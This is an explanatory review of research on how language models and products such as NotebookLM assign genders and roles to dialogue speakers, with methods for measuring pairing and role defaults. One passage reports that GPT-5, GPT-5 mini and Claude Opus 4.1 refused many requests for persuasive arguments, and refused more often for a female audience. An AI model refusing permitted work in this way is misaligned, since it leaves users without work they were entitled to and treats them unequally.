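People at Google chose the genders of the hosts in NotebookLM's podcasts. The product lead, Raiza Martin, said in Latent Space's October 2024 interview *How NotebookLM Was Made* that the team had a character designer and strong opinions about who the two hosts should be, and that they decided the hosts shouldn't say their names. She told the German news site heise online, in *Google's Audio Overviews*, that the voices came from actors and that the banter and the question-and-answer format were editorial decisions. Rettberg describes pairing a male and a female voice as another choice by Google's staff.

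Users have had little say in the speakers' genders. *PodEval* (2025), which compares podcast generators, lists NotebookLM as having two speakers and no choice of voices. Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook in July 2026 (Woodward, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, 2026), but the two-host "Deep Dive" is still the default format. Google's help page, *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*, lists settings for format, language and length and a box for written instructions, but no setting for the voices. The only format it lists without a pair of hosts is a short one with a single speaker.

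Android Authority reported that users had heard a third, male voice in their podcasts, and Google now lists an extra voice as a possible glitch. Some of the extra male speakers that Arnold and colleagues attributed to errors in their detection software may therefore have been real.

In one of Rettberg's experiments, the format completely replaced the genders in the source. Rettberg uploaded Jane Marcet's *Conversations on Chemistry*, an 1817 textbook in which a teacher, Mrs B., explains chemistry to two girls, Caroline and Emily. NotebookLM turned it into a conversation between a male and a female host. It also dropped the teaching roles. The hosts take turns being amazed at how much chemists knew, whereas Mrs B. corrects her pupils' mistakes.

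This fits the balance in roles and speaking time that Rettberg found more generally. The 20 podcasts behind the speaking-time figure appear to be the ones Rettberg made from a blank page. They are a good test of the hosts' built-in habits, but they can't show whether the roles stay balanced when a document includes an expert and a beginner.

Other podcast generators do fix the roles. The script prompt for *MoonCast* specifies a host who asks questions and sometimes misunderstands, and a guest with an impressive knowledge of the subject. The host may not introduce technical details. If a developer then gives the guest a man's voice and the host a woman's in every episode, the podcasts will have a default gender for each role, even though the language model wrote the script without any information about gender.

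### Practical reasons for a mixed pair

Developers and writers may have good reasons to prefer a man and a woman. In audio, a difference in pitch helps listeners tell the speakers apart. When Rettberg tried Otter.ai, a transcription service that usually separates human speakers well, it couldn't distinguish NotebookLM's hosts, so listeners may rely heavily on pitch to do so.

Distinct pronouns help in a similar way. In a story about a man and a woman, "she said" identifies the speaker, but in a story about two women the writer has to repeat their names or describe what each is doing. Gendered verb endings help even more. In a Polish conversation between a man and a woman, any first-person past-tense verb shows which of them is talking.

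If human writers have often used mixed pairs for these reasons, models may have learned the habit from their books and scripts, though no study cited here tests that explanation. Convenience is a weak argument for using a mixed pair every time, because two women can have voices that differ in pitch, age or accent. Developers who want mixed voices for clarity can also alternate which voice gets the expert's lines, so that the expert isn't always the same gender.

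## What male and female speakers are given to say and do

Once both speakers have a gender, stereotypes can still affect what they talk about, who knows things and who decides, who takes on which task, and how each of them talks. Researchers have tested all of these, but mostly with prompts that state everyone's gender. Such tests can show that a model treats women and men differently, but not whether it would make the expert a man if the prompt didn't specify the expert's gender.

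### Topics

Zhao and colleagues studied two-line dialogues that GPT-4 generated from little more than the speakers' genders. In the 2025 version of the study, people rather than language models sorted the dialogues by topic. Two graduate students chose seven topics. Five other graduate students scored every dialogue from 0 to 10 on each topic, and the topic with the highest total became the dialogue's label. The English percentages, shown in the table, hardly changed from the earlier version.

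| Topic | Two women | Woman speaks first to a man | Man speaks first to a woman | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and general talk | 30% | 34% | 64% | 16% |
| Appearance | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hobbies and activities | 16% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Careers and personal development | 42% | 6% | 10% | 56% |
| Complaints and conflicts | 0% | 38% | 6% | 6% |
| Affection and goodwill | 0% | 2% | 18% | 0% |
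| Family and housework | 4% | 20% | 2% | 6% |

In mixed pairs, the topic often determines each person's part. In one published example, a woman complains that a man has forgotten their anniversary again, and he apologises. In another, a woman asks a man to fix a flickering light, and he promises to do it after dinner. When the man speaks first, he may compliment her eyes or her laugh. Many of these people sound like couples, although the prompt didn't mention a relationship. In the examples with two women or two men, the speakers discuss topics such as a promotion, a project report, a museum exhibition and sport ("Did you catch the game?").

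The stereotypes vary by language. Appearance was the topic of 40% to 52% of the dialogues between two women in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but only 6% to 8% in English, French and Spanish. It was almost never the topic for other gender pairings. In Chinese, half of the dialogues in which a woman spoke first to a man were complaints, and 80% of those in which a man spoke first to a woman expressed affection or goodwill. Complaints were rare in Japanese and Korean. In Korean, 62% of the dialogues between two men were about hobbies.

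In all six languages, dialogues between two men were the most likely to be about careers. An average of 41% of them were, compared with 24% of those between two women. As in English, careers were less common in mixed dialogues in French, Spanish and Chinese, where they were the topic of no more than 5%, averaged over both speaking orders, compared with 22% to 24% between two women. In Japanese the figure was 22% for both, and in Korean the gap was only three percentage points.

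Zhao and colleagues describe 100 dialogues for each arrangement, but every percentage in their 2025 tables is even, which suggests that they counted only 50. With 50 dialogues per arrangement, the difference on careers in English between pairs of men and pairs of women could easily be due to chance, but the difference between same-gender and mixed pairs is too large for that.

The pattern also differed between models. GPT-3 wrote mostly greetings, and its complaints came mainly from women talking to other women, whereas GPT-4's came mainly from women talking to men. The bare prompt may exaggerate such effects, since it gives the model only the speakers' genders to build a scene from. A request for a conversation about a delayed train would leave less room for stereotyped topics, but the speakers could still be given stereotyped roles.

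### Expertise and authority

A dialogue can give a woman expertise without the authority to make decisions, for example when a female engineer explains a fault and her male boss decides what to do about it. A researcher who counts only which speaker explains things would score that dialogue as favourable to women.

*Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025) measures the two separately. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini write 4,050 short workplace dialogues in French, German and Russian. The dialogues covered 30 occupations from American and European labour statistics, of which 10 were mostly male, 10 balanced and 10 mostly female. In one scenario, a manager tells an AI assistant about promoting an employee. In another, a supervisor nominates someone for Employee of the Month. In the third, an AI assistant introduces a new employee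 to a senior mentor.

The study usually tracks the gender of a person the speakers discuss. The speakers are an AI system and a manager, supervisor or new recruit. The promotion and award prompts call the employee "they", so the model must choose masculine or feminine forms for that person in the target language. The mentor prompt contains "[He/She]", which limits the choice to two genders. The results therefore concern how two speakers portray a third person more than how a man and a woman divide a conversation.

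Software counted the masculine and feminine words in each dialogue, and 60% of them were masculine. The masculine share was above half for every model in every scenario and language. It ranged from 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78% for GPT-4o, both in Russian dialogues about awards.

The 60% is a share of words, so it doesn't mean 60% of the employees were men. The researchers assume that nearly all the gendered words in a dialogue refer to the employee, but their software also counted articles such as the French *un* and *une*. These have a gender even when they go with a noun for a thing, as in *une promotion*. The paper doesn't mention excluding such cases, so some of the masculine majority may come from ordinary nouns. The figure is also less striking when compared with real jobs. Women make up 47% of workers on average across the 30 occupations, so a model that copied the labour market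 would make about 53% of the employees men.

GPT-4o judged a sample of 810 dialogues for expertise and authority. For each one, it recorded who held the most authority, who made the decisions and who had the expertise: a man, a woman, both equally or neither. It also scored the balance of power from −2 (strongly favouring women) to +2 (strongly favouring men).

| Language | Expertise with a woman | Expertise with a man | Average power score |
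|---|---|---|---|
| German | 65.2% | 33.7% | −0.14 |
| French | 57.8% | 40.0% | +0.10 |
| Russian | 53.9% | 42.7% | −0.02 |

Women had the expertise more often than men in all three languages, but in French, men held authority more often (37.9% of the dialogues, compared with 28.7% for women). The researchers call this an authority-expertise paradox and compare it to the glass ceiling, the barrier that keeps qualified women out of senior posts.

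The scenarios could produce much of this gap. When an employee is up for promotion or an award, other people praise the employee's skills and decide the employee's future. If the employee is a woman, the judge will tend to credit her with expertise and the manager with authority. This would indicate bias only if male employees in the same position received more authority, or if the models usually made the manager a man. The judge's answers can't be used to check either possibility, because the judge recorded the gender of the person with authority but not whether that person was the employee or the manager.

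The power scores are also close to zero, and in German the average slightly favours women. The scores differ more between models. GPT-4o's dialogues average +0.26 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.18, although masculine words are in the majority for both.

The judge's answers may also be unreliable. GPT-4o assessed some dialogues that it had written itself, and the paper doesn't describe any check of its answers by people. The judging prompt also gave the percentage of women in the occupation. When a dialogue about a nurse was unclear, the figure "86.8% female" could have led GPT-4o to record the expert as a woman. This might help explain why women were recorded as having most of the expertise in dialogues where most of the gendered words were masculine. The paper also reports a result for customer service scenarios, which don't appear in its design. It is useful to measure expertise and authority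 separately, but this study is weak evidence for how models divide them between men and women.

*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tested how models that accept both images and text portray pairs of characters in different relationships. Women often had leading or high-status roles that moved the plot along, but the models seldom developed them as vivid individuals. All the models also portrayed women as warmer and gave different ranks to characters who should have been equals.

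### Tasks and leadership

A model can also assign roles when several characters divide up a job. Borah and Mihalcea (2024) studied this in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small open model Mistral 7B. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is unusual because the characters can argue about who does what.

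GPT-4 wrote 111 scenarios, each with three or four named characters and as many tasks as characters. Some tasks were stereotypically male and some stereotypically female. In one scenario, Rachel, Alex, James and Lily have to run a computer lab. Two tasks involve fixing computers, and the other two are managing the sign-in sheet and the schedule.

A separate copy of the model played each character and was given only everyone's name and gender. Each copy, or agent, first assigned the tasks without seeing the others' choices. The agents then discussed their assignments for two rounds, with instructions to defend their own choices, stay open to other views and try to agree by the end. Finally, each agent assigned the tasks again.

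Borah and Mihalcea classified an assignment as stereotyped if the tasks went mostly to the expected gender, anti-stereotyped if they went mostly the other way, and neutral if men and women shared both kinds of task. The bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the proportion of stereotyped assignments minus the proportion of anti-stereotyped ones.

With two men, two women and two tasks of each kind, there are six ways to choose who gets the "male" tasks. One gives both to the men, one gives both to the women, and four split them. Random assignment would therefore produce 17% stereotyped, 17% anti-stereotyped and 67% neutral assignments, for a score of 0. When a single copy of GPT-4 assigned all the tasks without discussion, 71% of its assignments were stereotyped and 1% anti-stereotyped.

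| Model | Single copy, no discussion | Agents before discussion | Agents after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Discussion between agents made the assignments more stereotyped for every model, though the change for Mistral was tiny. Groups didn't always end up more biased than a single model, since GPT-4's agents were still less biased after discussion than one copy of GPT-4 working alone.

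In a second version of the experiment, the researchers privately told every agent to claim the same task in the first round. Scores rose much more in this version, from 0.27 to 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.25 to 0.57 for Mistral. The instruction disrupted the stereotyped split at the start, so part of the later rise probably came from the instruction's effect wearing off. GPT-4's score rose from 0.49 to 0.62, but the starting figure is unreliable because it is based on three percentages that add up to 117%.

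Borah and Mihalcea suggest two explanations from psychology: groupthink, in which people suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, and stereotype threat, in which worry about confirming a stereotype harms a person's performance. Groupthink fits better because the agents had instructions to reach a consensus. Stereotype threat is little more than an analogy, since the experiment didn't measure anything like anxiety or performance.

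A simpler explanation is that agents moved towards the most common first answer. For GPT-3.5 and Mistral, 54% of the first assignments were stereotyped, so agreeing with the majority would usually mean agreeing on a stereotype. This can't fully explain the shift, because GPT-4's first assignments were slightly more often neutral (49%) than stereotyped (47%), yet 58% were stereotyped after the discussion. The agents' arguments may also have led them towards stereotypes. They had no information about anyone's skills, so they had only gender to use in defending their choices. In a case study of a computer science project, agents justified their choices by describing the men as logical and technically strong and the women as creative and organised.

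The case study also had four agents, called Amy, Maya, Richard and Ben, choose a team leader in five runs with each model. GPT-4's agents chose a man every time. Agents using GPT-3.5 and Mistral did so 60% of the time, which is compatible with chance in such a small test. The agents credited female leaders with organisation and coordination, and male leaders with understanding the whole project.

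Men also got most of the blame. When the agents had to name one person responsible for a missed deadline, they chose a man in 70% to 80% of cases, often because they assumed he had the most important and time-consuming part of the work. Because the blame came from this assumption, a count of negative remarks alone would wrongly suggest that the models were biased against men.

### Manner of speech

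Two people can have the same role and still talk differently. Job interviews are a convenient way to test this because the applicant's role is fixed. In *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude answer five common interview questions for applicants to 60 jobs, using 70 male and 70 female names. The prompt showed the applicant's gender through the name and a pronoun. A program counted words in 51 categories, such as emotion, achievement and risk.

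The answers for men were longer and contained more language about achievement and taking risks, while those for women had more about other people, feelings and needs. These differences were mostly consistent across the models and questions, and there tended to be more of them for jobs dominated by men. There were enough answers for even small differences to be statistically significant, so the consistency is better evidence of a stereotype than the significance tests are. Word counts also miss context. Three researchers reviewed answers about a weakness and found that almost 98% of them emphasised a strength, which a count of negative words would not reveal.

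Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, tested newer models but varied the recipient's gender instead of the speaker's. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in one word, such as a request for a message asking "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. They gave thirteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience.

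GPT-4o scored the difference between the two texts in each pair on 19 features of persuasive language, from −3 to 3. It scored each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first text. Across the models, text for women was more affectionate, polite, emotional and focused on relationships, while text for men was more direct, logical and focused on tasks and achievement. For example, Llama 3.3's text encouraged a brother to learn a language for his career and travel, but encouraged a sister to learn one for the quality time together.

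Word counts from Llama 3.3 give an idea of the size of these differences:

| Type of text | More common for women | More common for men |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | "dear" (12 against 1), "wonderful" (12 against 3) | "hey" (32 against 16), "bro" (7 against 0) |
| Arguments | "family" (62 against 32), "child" (31 against 4) | "freedom" (35 against 14), "innovation" (27 against 2) |

The messages are stronger evidence of an unprompted stereotype, even though their differences look smaller, because a request for a message to a female coworker mentions gender only in passing. Asking for an argument "targeting a female audience" encourages the model to adapt its case to women.

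A different judging model gave similar results, and so did GPT-4o after the researchers replaced gendered words such as "woman" with neutral ones. Human annotators also found the texts for women warmer and those for men more practical on average. But they often disagreed about individual pairs, which suggests that the stereotype is easier to see across many texts than in any one of them.

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 differentiated between women and men significantly more than GPT-4.1 did in the messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many of the requests for arguments that the researchers left them out of that comparison. All three refused more often when the audience was female. GPT-5 refused 85% of the requests for a female audience and 69% of those for a male audience. The differences in style persisted when GPT-5 mini wrote its messages in 15 other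 languages, and they didn't correlate with a measure of gender inequality in the countries where people speak those languages.

The effects of the speaker's and the listener's gender could interact in dialogue. If Kong and colleagues' results carried over, women would talk more about feelings than men would. If Pauli and colleagues' results did too, speakers would address women more warmly than men. These tendencies would partly cancel out in a mixed pair, where the woman addresses a man and the man addresses a woman, but would reinforce each other between two women or two men. A researcher who compared only men and women in mixed pairs might therefore underestimate how much gender affects a model's writing. No study cited here has tested this.

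Instructions can also directly tell a model to write in a masculine or feminine style, as *A Cracked Mirror* did with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5. Some of the people who chatted with these models didn't want to infer gender from style at all, or didn't want to rely on stereotypes to do so.

### Who chose the gender

Only a gender that the model chose can show a role default, so the next table sorts the evidence by who chose it.

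| Study | Whose gender | Who chose it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, dialogues | Both speakers | Researchers | Topics differed by pair |
| Borah and Mihalcea | Everyone dividing the tasks | Researchers | Tasks mostly followed stereotypes |
| Kong and colleagues | The applicant | Researchers | Men's answers stressed achievement, women's stressed people and feelings |
| Pauli and colleagues | The recipient | Researchers | Warmer text for women, more direct text for men |
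| *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* | Usually an employee under discussion | Model | Mostly masculine words, but expertise more often with women |
| Zhao and colleagues, pronouns | A person described by one adjective | Model | "He" for talent and drive, "she" for looks |
| Puhach and colleagues | A single speaker | Model | No strong stereotype for most professions |

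The pronoun result comes from a separate test in which ChatGPT had to complete a sentence about "the most intelligent person I have ever seen" with "he" or "she". The test covered 108 adjectives, including "intelligent". In English, Chinese and Japanese, ChatGPT tended to choose "he" for words about talent or determination and "she" for words about appearance. Caring words as a group showed hardly any difference. The test clearly shows a model choosing a gender to match a trait, but the model had to choose "he" or "she", which a dialogue might not require.

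The speech model Bark mostly didn't follow gender stereotypes, either for professions or for a second set of words with gendered associations. For the second set, its voices matched the stereotype only 17% of the time. Some of the translation systems that Dawkins and colleagues tested followed stereotypes more closely, so whether a model assigns gender by role seems to depend on the model and the task.

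The most direct test of a role default in dialogue would be to have a model write a conversation between two people with fixed roles, such as an expert and a beginner, and choose both of their genders. None of these studies did this. NotebookLM's hosts speak for equal lengths of time, but they can't replace this test because Google chose their voices in advance.

The studies that stated the speakers' genders in the prompt are still relevant to systems that work in stages, such as the one Vasselli and colleagues built. When GPT-4o wrote the lines, its prompt already included these genders, as did the prompts in the experiments on topics, tasks and manner.

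## Measuring pairings and roles across a corpus

A few hundred generated dialogues are enough to test a model for both defaults. The researcher decides what to count, identifies each speaker's gender, tabulates the pairs and compares the result with a baseline, then checks which roles the men and women have in the mixed pairs. The arithmetic is simple, but identifying the genders correctly and choosing a baseline are harder.

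### What to count

Pairing is a property of a dialogue, so each dialogue should count once, regardless of length. Suppose a corpus consists of a 16-turn dialogue between a man and a woman and an 8-turn dialogue between two women. Half of the dialogues are mixed, but counting by turns would put the mixed share at two-thirds. Speakers are the right unit for counting men and women, and turns or words are better for measuring who talks most.

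The dialogues should come from separate requests that don't specify either speaker's gender, and they should cover many different scenes. A set of 400 dialogues between a nurse and a patient would mostly show how the model assigns gender to nurses and patients. Dialogues whose prompts or source texts contain clues to a speaker's gender, as many *DailyDialog* conversations do, should go in a separate table. Conversations with three or more speakers should also be tabulated separately, since each contains several pairs.

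When about half the dialogues in a sample have mixed-gender pairs, the margin of error for that share is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 dialogues and about 5 points with 400.

### Extracting each speaker's gender

First names are the quickest evidence of a character's gender. Khan, Griffiths and colleagues (2026), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, classified film characters with gender-guesser, a free program that looks up first names. They warn that such programs may misclassify non-Western names and can't identify non-binary characters. European names can also be misclassified. Andrea is a man in the textbook Marinari analysed in *Gender Representations in the Dialogs of an Italian as a Foreign Language*, but a program based on English names would probably classify him as a woman.

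Scripts may also call a speaker only "Clerk" or "Speaker 1". Khan and colleagues' main table covers 2,532 of the roughly 4,600 film lines in their data. They don't explain the difference, but a likely cause is that the program couldn't classify some names. If unnamed guards and bartenders are mostly men, leaving them out makes the films look more balanced than they are.

Pronouns are rare in dialogue, and even one that seems to indicate a character's gender can be misleading. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a love story that began at the altar with "the nurse and his partner". In some continuations, the nurse was a woman and "his" referred to the man marrying her, so a program that used only the first pronoun would have recorded a male nurse.

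Word endings are strong evidence of speakers' gender when they describe themselves. An Italian who says *sono stanca* ("I'm tired") is a woman. But *sei stanca?* ("are you tired?") shows the listener's gender, so the program has to identify whom each word describes. It should ignore masculine plurals, which can also describe mixed groups. Many dialogues will contain no useful endings. A speaker with conflicting endings should be classed as "unclear".

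A stated label avoids this interpretation. Vasselli and colleagues could read M, F or X directly from the biographies that GPT-4o wrote. But a later stage can change the gender, as happened to the non-binary speaker who became a man in Italian and German, so researchers who want to know what readers will see should also check the finished text. Asking for a label may also make the model choose a gender it would otherwise have left open.

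The most flexible method is to have another language model judge the dialogue. Rios-Sialer used three judges (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and averaged their verdicts. They answered separate questions about whether the nurse was male, whether the nurse was female, whether the couple was mixed and whether it was same-sex. When the story had no set opening, the judges gave the nurse neither gender in about a quarter of their verdicts, but they found a mixed couple 99% of the time. This may be because a story can show that Sarah and Daniel are in love without making clear which of them is the nurse. Separate questions reveal such cases, which matter for measuring roles.

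A judge may have the same default as the model it is judging. If one speaker is clearly a man and the other could be anyone, a judge that defaults to mixed pairs will label the other speaker a woman. Using three judges doesn't remove this problem if all three share the default. The judge's options should at least include "unclear". Researchers can also test the judge on dialogues they have written to contain no gender clues, where any man-woman pair it reports must come from the judge rather than the text.

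A study can combine several kinds of evidence about a speaker's gender. Sherman, in *Uncovering Cultural Bias in EFL Textbooks*, went with the majority of the available clues, including pictures and recorded voices, and left ambiguous characters out of the results. A study that excludes speakers should report how many, because the remaining dialogues may be unusual. For instance, married couples tend to reveal their genders more often than colleagues discussing a printer.

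### Checking the labels by hand

Random errors in labeling speakers' gender make a default toward male-female pairs look weaker than it is. If every dialogue in a corpus has one male and one female speaker, and a program mislabels 5% of speakers at random, about 9.5% of the pairs will appear to be same-gender. A program biased toward labeling pairs as mixed will instead exaggerate the default. Researchers therefore need to know the error rate for each kind of pair as well as the overall rate.

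Two people can check the program's labels by labeling a sample of dialogues without seeing its answers or each other's. If they often disagree, the text is probably too ambiguous to label reliably. Otherwise, a table comparing their labels with the program's will show which labels the program confuses.

The sample should include extra dialogues that the program labelled as same-gender or unclear. If only 2% of the pairs are two women, a random sample of 100 dialogues will contain about two of them, which is too few to check. The researcher has to weight the results to correct for the extra dialogues. Even if the checkers find no mistakes among 100 randomly chosen speakers, the true error rate could be about 3%. In a corpus of mostly mixed pairs, an error rate that high would create more false same-gender pairs than the 2% that are real.

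### Comparing the pairs with chance

The marginal share, p, is the proportion of all speakers who are men. If the two speakers' genders were unrelated, the first would be a man and the second a woman in p(1 − p) of the dialogues, and the order would be reversed in another p(1 − p). The expected share of mixed-gender dialogues is therefore 2p(1 − p). It is 50% when men and women are equally common and 18% when nine speakers in ten are men.

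The pairing correlation, r, compares the observed mixed share with the expected one:

r = 1 − (observed mixed share) / (2p(1 − p))

It is 0 when the two shares are equal, 1 when no pair is mixed and −1 when every pair is mixed. Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* defines a more general version to measure how much people or things connect with others of their own type. The general version is 0.59 for American college football teams, which tend to play opponents from their own conference.

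The published percentages for Dialogue Act Script imply 100 men, 96 women and 4 non-binary people in every 100 dialogues, so a head count reveals no problem. The pairing correlation, however, is strongly negative. Excluding pairs that include a non-binary person leaves 96 dialogues, of which 88 are mixed. Men are 100 of the 192 speakers, so p is 0.52 and the expected mixed share is 49.9%. The observed share is 88/96, or 91.7%, so r is 1 − 0.917/0.499, or about −0.84.

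Newman's general formula can include the non-binary speakers:

r = (s − e) / (1 − e)

Here s is the observed share of pairs in which both speakers have the same gender, and e is the share expected by chance, the sum of the squared marginal shares. For Dialogue Act Script, s is 0.08 and e is 0.50² + 0.48² + 0.02², or 0.481, so r is −0.77. The result is slightly less extreme because chance produces more mixed pairs with three categories.

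The next table shows the uncertainty for 80 and 50 dialogues, the two most likely totals behind these percentages. The ranges come from Wilson's formula, a standard method that works well for shares near 0% or 100%. The ranges for r exclude non-binary speakers and treat p as fixed.

| | 80 dialogues | 50 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Male-female dialogues | 70 | 44 |
| 95% range for the male-female share | 78.5% to 93.1% | 76.2% to 94.4% |
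| Pairing correlation | −0.82 | −0.84 |
| 95% range for the pairing correlation | −0.91 to −0.65 | −0.94 to −0.61 |

With either total, r is far below zero. Newman also describes the jackknife, which estimates the uncertainty without treating p as fixed. The researcher recalculates r with each pair left out in turn, adds up the squared changes and takes the square root of the sum. For the counts in the table, this gives a standard error of about 0.07 for 80 dialogues and 0.08 for 50.

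The pairing correlation r should be reported with p and the share of each kind of pair, so that readers can easily recognise when the gender balance limits r or leaves it undefined. The correlation can reach −1 only when men and women are equally common. If a third of the speakers are women, there are too few women to pair with every man, and r can't fall below −0.5. If all the speakers are men, the expected mixed share is zero and r is undefined. Random labelling errors also pull r towards zero. With equal numbers of men and women, a 5% error rate would change an r of −1 to −0.81.

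### A comparison with film screenplays

To collect Khan and colleagues' data on human-written film dialogue, two psychology students read 38 screenplays for films released between 1972 and 2017 and marked who was speaking and, where possible, who was being addressed. The table compares the observed number of lines with the number expected if the speaker's gender and the addressee's gender were unrelated.

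| Speaker and person addressed | Observed lines | Expected lines |
|---|---|---|
| Two men | 1,019 (40.2%) | 1,129 (44.6%) |
| A man and a woman | 1,344 (53.1%) | 1,123 (44.4%) |
| Two women | 169 (6.7%) | 279 (11.0%) |

Men are 67% of the speakers and people addressed in these screenplays, so chance alone would produce even more lines between men than there are. The pairing correlation is about −0.20, which means the screenplays lean towards mixed pairs, though much less than GPT-4o did. Khan and colleagues instead describe the large number of lines between men as male homophily, a tendency to associate with one's own kind.

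The size of the cast may explain some of this. Characters don't usually address themselves, so in a scene with two men and two women, each speaker has one possible listener of the same gender and two of the other. If speakers chose listeners at random, two-thirds of the lines would be mixed-gender.

The same problem affects the paper's result for scenes with at least as many women as men. In those scenes, women addressed men in 44.6% of all lines and other women in only 12.7%, and r is about −0.74. Khan and colleagues conclude that attention stays on men even when women are well represented. However, those scenes include every scene with one man and one woman, where the woman can only address the man. A fairer test would use only scenes in which each woman could address either a man or another woman.

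The film figures also count lines, while those for GPT-4o count whole dialogues. A long argument between a husband and wife contributes dozens of mixed lines but is only one conversation. In scenes with at least four speakers, the person addressed replied directly to 66.0% of mixed lines and 50.5% of same-gender ones. Mixed exchanges may therefore last longer, which would make the mixed share higher for lines than for conversations. Lines from the same film also aren't independent, so the 2,532 lines provide much less evidence than 2,532 separate dialogues would.

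The films and GPT-4o's biographies have few female pairs for different reasons. In the films, only 11% of lines would be between women even if the speakers' genders were unrelated, because women have so few of the parts. In the Dialogue Act Script figures, about 23% of dialogues would be between two women if the speakers' genders were unrelated, but the actual figure is 2%. Adding women would therefore increase the share of female pairs in the films. GPT-4o's biographies already include nearly enough women, so the pairings would have to change instead.

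### Measuring parts within mixed pairs

The simplest measure of a role default is the share of mixed dialogues in which the man holds a part, minus the share in which the woman does. Both speakers are in the same scene, so differences between scenes can't explain the result. This invented example covers 100 mixed dialogues:

| Part | Only the man | Only the woman | Both | Neither | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
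| Expert | 55 | 25 | 5 | 15 | +0.30 |
| Initiator (speaks first) | 52 | 48 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Decision-maker | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | +0.20 |

The man is an expert in 60 dialogues and the woman in 30, so the difference is +0.30. Dialogues in which both or neither have the role count as zero. The standard error is √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n, where a is the number of dialogues in which only the man has the role, b is the number in which only the woman does, and n is the total. The 95% range is about +0.13 to +0.47 for experts and +0.05 to +0.35 for decision-makers, but −0.16 to +0.24 for initiators. In this example, the model tends to make men the experts and decision-makers, but there is no clear sign that it has them speak first more often than women.

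Speaking order can still distort the other differences. If men usually speak first and the first speaker usually asks for help, women will tend to be the experts for that reason alone. Researchers can check this by calculating each difference separately for dialogues that a man starts and dialogues that a woman starts. They should also look at how often women are experts when talking to other women, which a table of mixed pairs can't show.

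The parts need definitions that two people can apply in the same way. Researchers who study language textbooks have worked on this for decades, because students often read the dialogues aloud and so practise the characters' roles. Sherman adopted a scheme from Poulou's 1997 study of Greek textbooks, in which an expert is anyone who appears in an occupational role. In the English textbook *World Link 2*, the female experts were a politician, a detective and a receptionist, and the male experts were a politician, a detective and a shop clerk. The scheme is easy to apply, but it counts every receptionist as an expert and every customer as a non-expert, even when the customer knows more.

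Marinari's study of the Italian textbook *In Giro per l'Italia* records who starts and ends each mixed-gender dialogue, how many turns and words each gender has, and four functions of language: exchanging information, influencing someone's behaviour, expressing feelings, and keeping a conversation or relationship going. It also separates asking for information from giving it, and orders from advice, offers and requests. Marinari found a fair balance of characters and roles, but women expressed feelings more, while men did more of the other three functions.

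The first 48 two-person dialogues in the textbook include 20 between a man and a woman. Men start 12 of these and have 57 of the 112 turns. Two speakers normally alternate turns, so word counts are more informative. Men speak 632 of the 1,143 words, or 55%. More than half of that gap comes from a single dialogue, in which a male student says 91 words and a female teacher says 25. Calculating each speaker's share within each dialogue before averaging keeps one talkative character from determining the result.

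Dialogue Act Script's turn labels and biographies contain most of the data needed for this analysis. Researchers could count how often men and women inform or ask in mixed pairs, using only the conversations where GPT-4o was free to choose both genders. This would test whether GPT-4o tended to make the more knowledgeable speaker a man. The labels would need checking, especially those for directives, which are requests and orders. When Vasselli and colleagues tested GPT-4o on *DailyDialog*'s simpler set of four labels, it scored 0.92 for informing and 0.94 for questions, but only 0.63 for directives, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

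### Choosing a baseline

The pairing correlation uses independence as its baseline, meaning that one speaker's gender is unrelated to the other's. This baseline needs no outside data, but it takes the corpus's overall share of men and women as given, so a corpus can match it while having few female speakers. If 90% of speakers were men and r were 0, only 1% of the dialogues would be between two women.

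Real conversation is another possible baseline, and research on infectious disease provides some data. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Sex Differences in Social Contact Patterns* (Horton, Hoey and colleagues, 2020) combined 21 surveys from 17 countries to study the spread of tuberculosis. Participants listed their contacts, usually defined as people they had touched or had at least a short conversation with. In the median survey, 56% of men's contacts with other adults were with men, and 59% of women's were with women. If men and women had equal numbers of contacts, these figures would correspond to a mixed share of 41% to 44% and a pairing correlation between +0.12 and +0.18.

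These contacts differ from written dialogues. A chat with a cashier counts as much as an evening with a friend, and Horton and colleagues didn't compare how long or intimate the contacts were. In 14 of the 15 surveys that allowed a comparison, adults mixed more with their own sex outside the home than inside it. In one survey in Zimbabwe, contrary to the usual pattern, both men and women mixed more with the other sex.

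Closer relationships may be even less mixed by sex. Miller, Zalwango and colleagues (2021), in *Association between tuberculosis in men and social network structure in Kampala, Uganda*, asked people to list their household and others they regularly spent hours with. They counted 9,079 ties between people of the same sex and 5,228 between a male and a female, which gives a correlation of +0.26 by Newman's formula. Their network started from tuberculosis patients and a matched group without the disease, more than two-thirds of them men. It also included children, so it doesn't represent the city's adults.

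The next table puts these figures beside those from the dialogues. The GPT-4o row leaves out pairs with a non-binary speaker.

| Source | What was counted | Mixed share | Pairing correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasselli and colleagues | GPT-4o's dialogues after the new instruction | 92% | −0.84 |
| Khan and colleagues | Lines in film screenplays | 53% | −0.20 |
| Marinari | First 48 two-person dialogues in a textbook | 42% | +0.17 |
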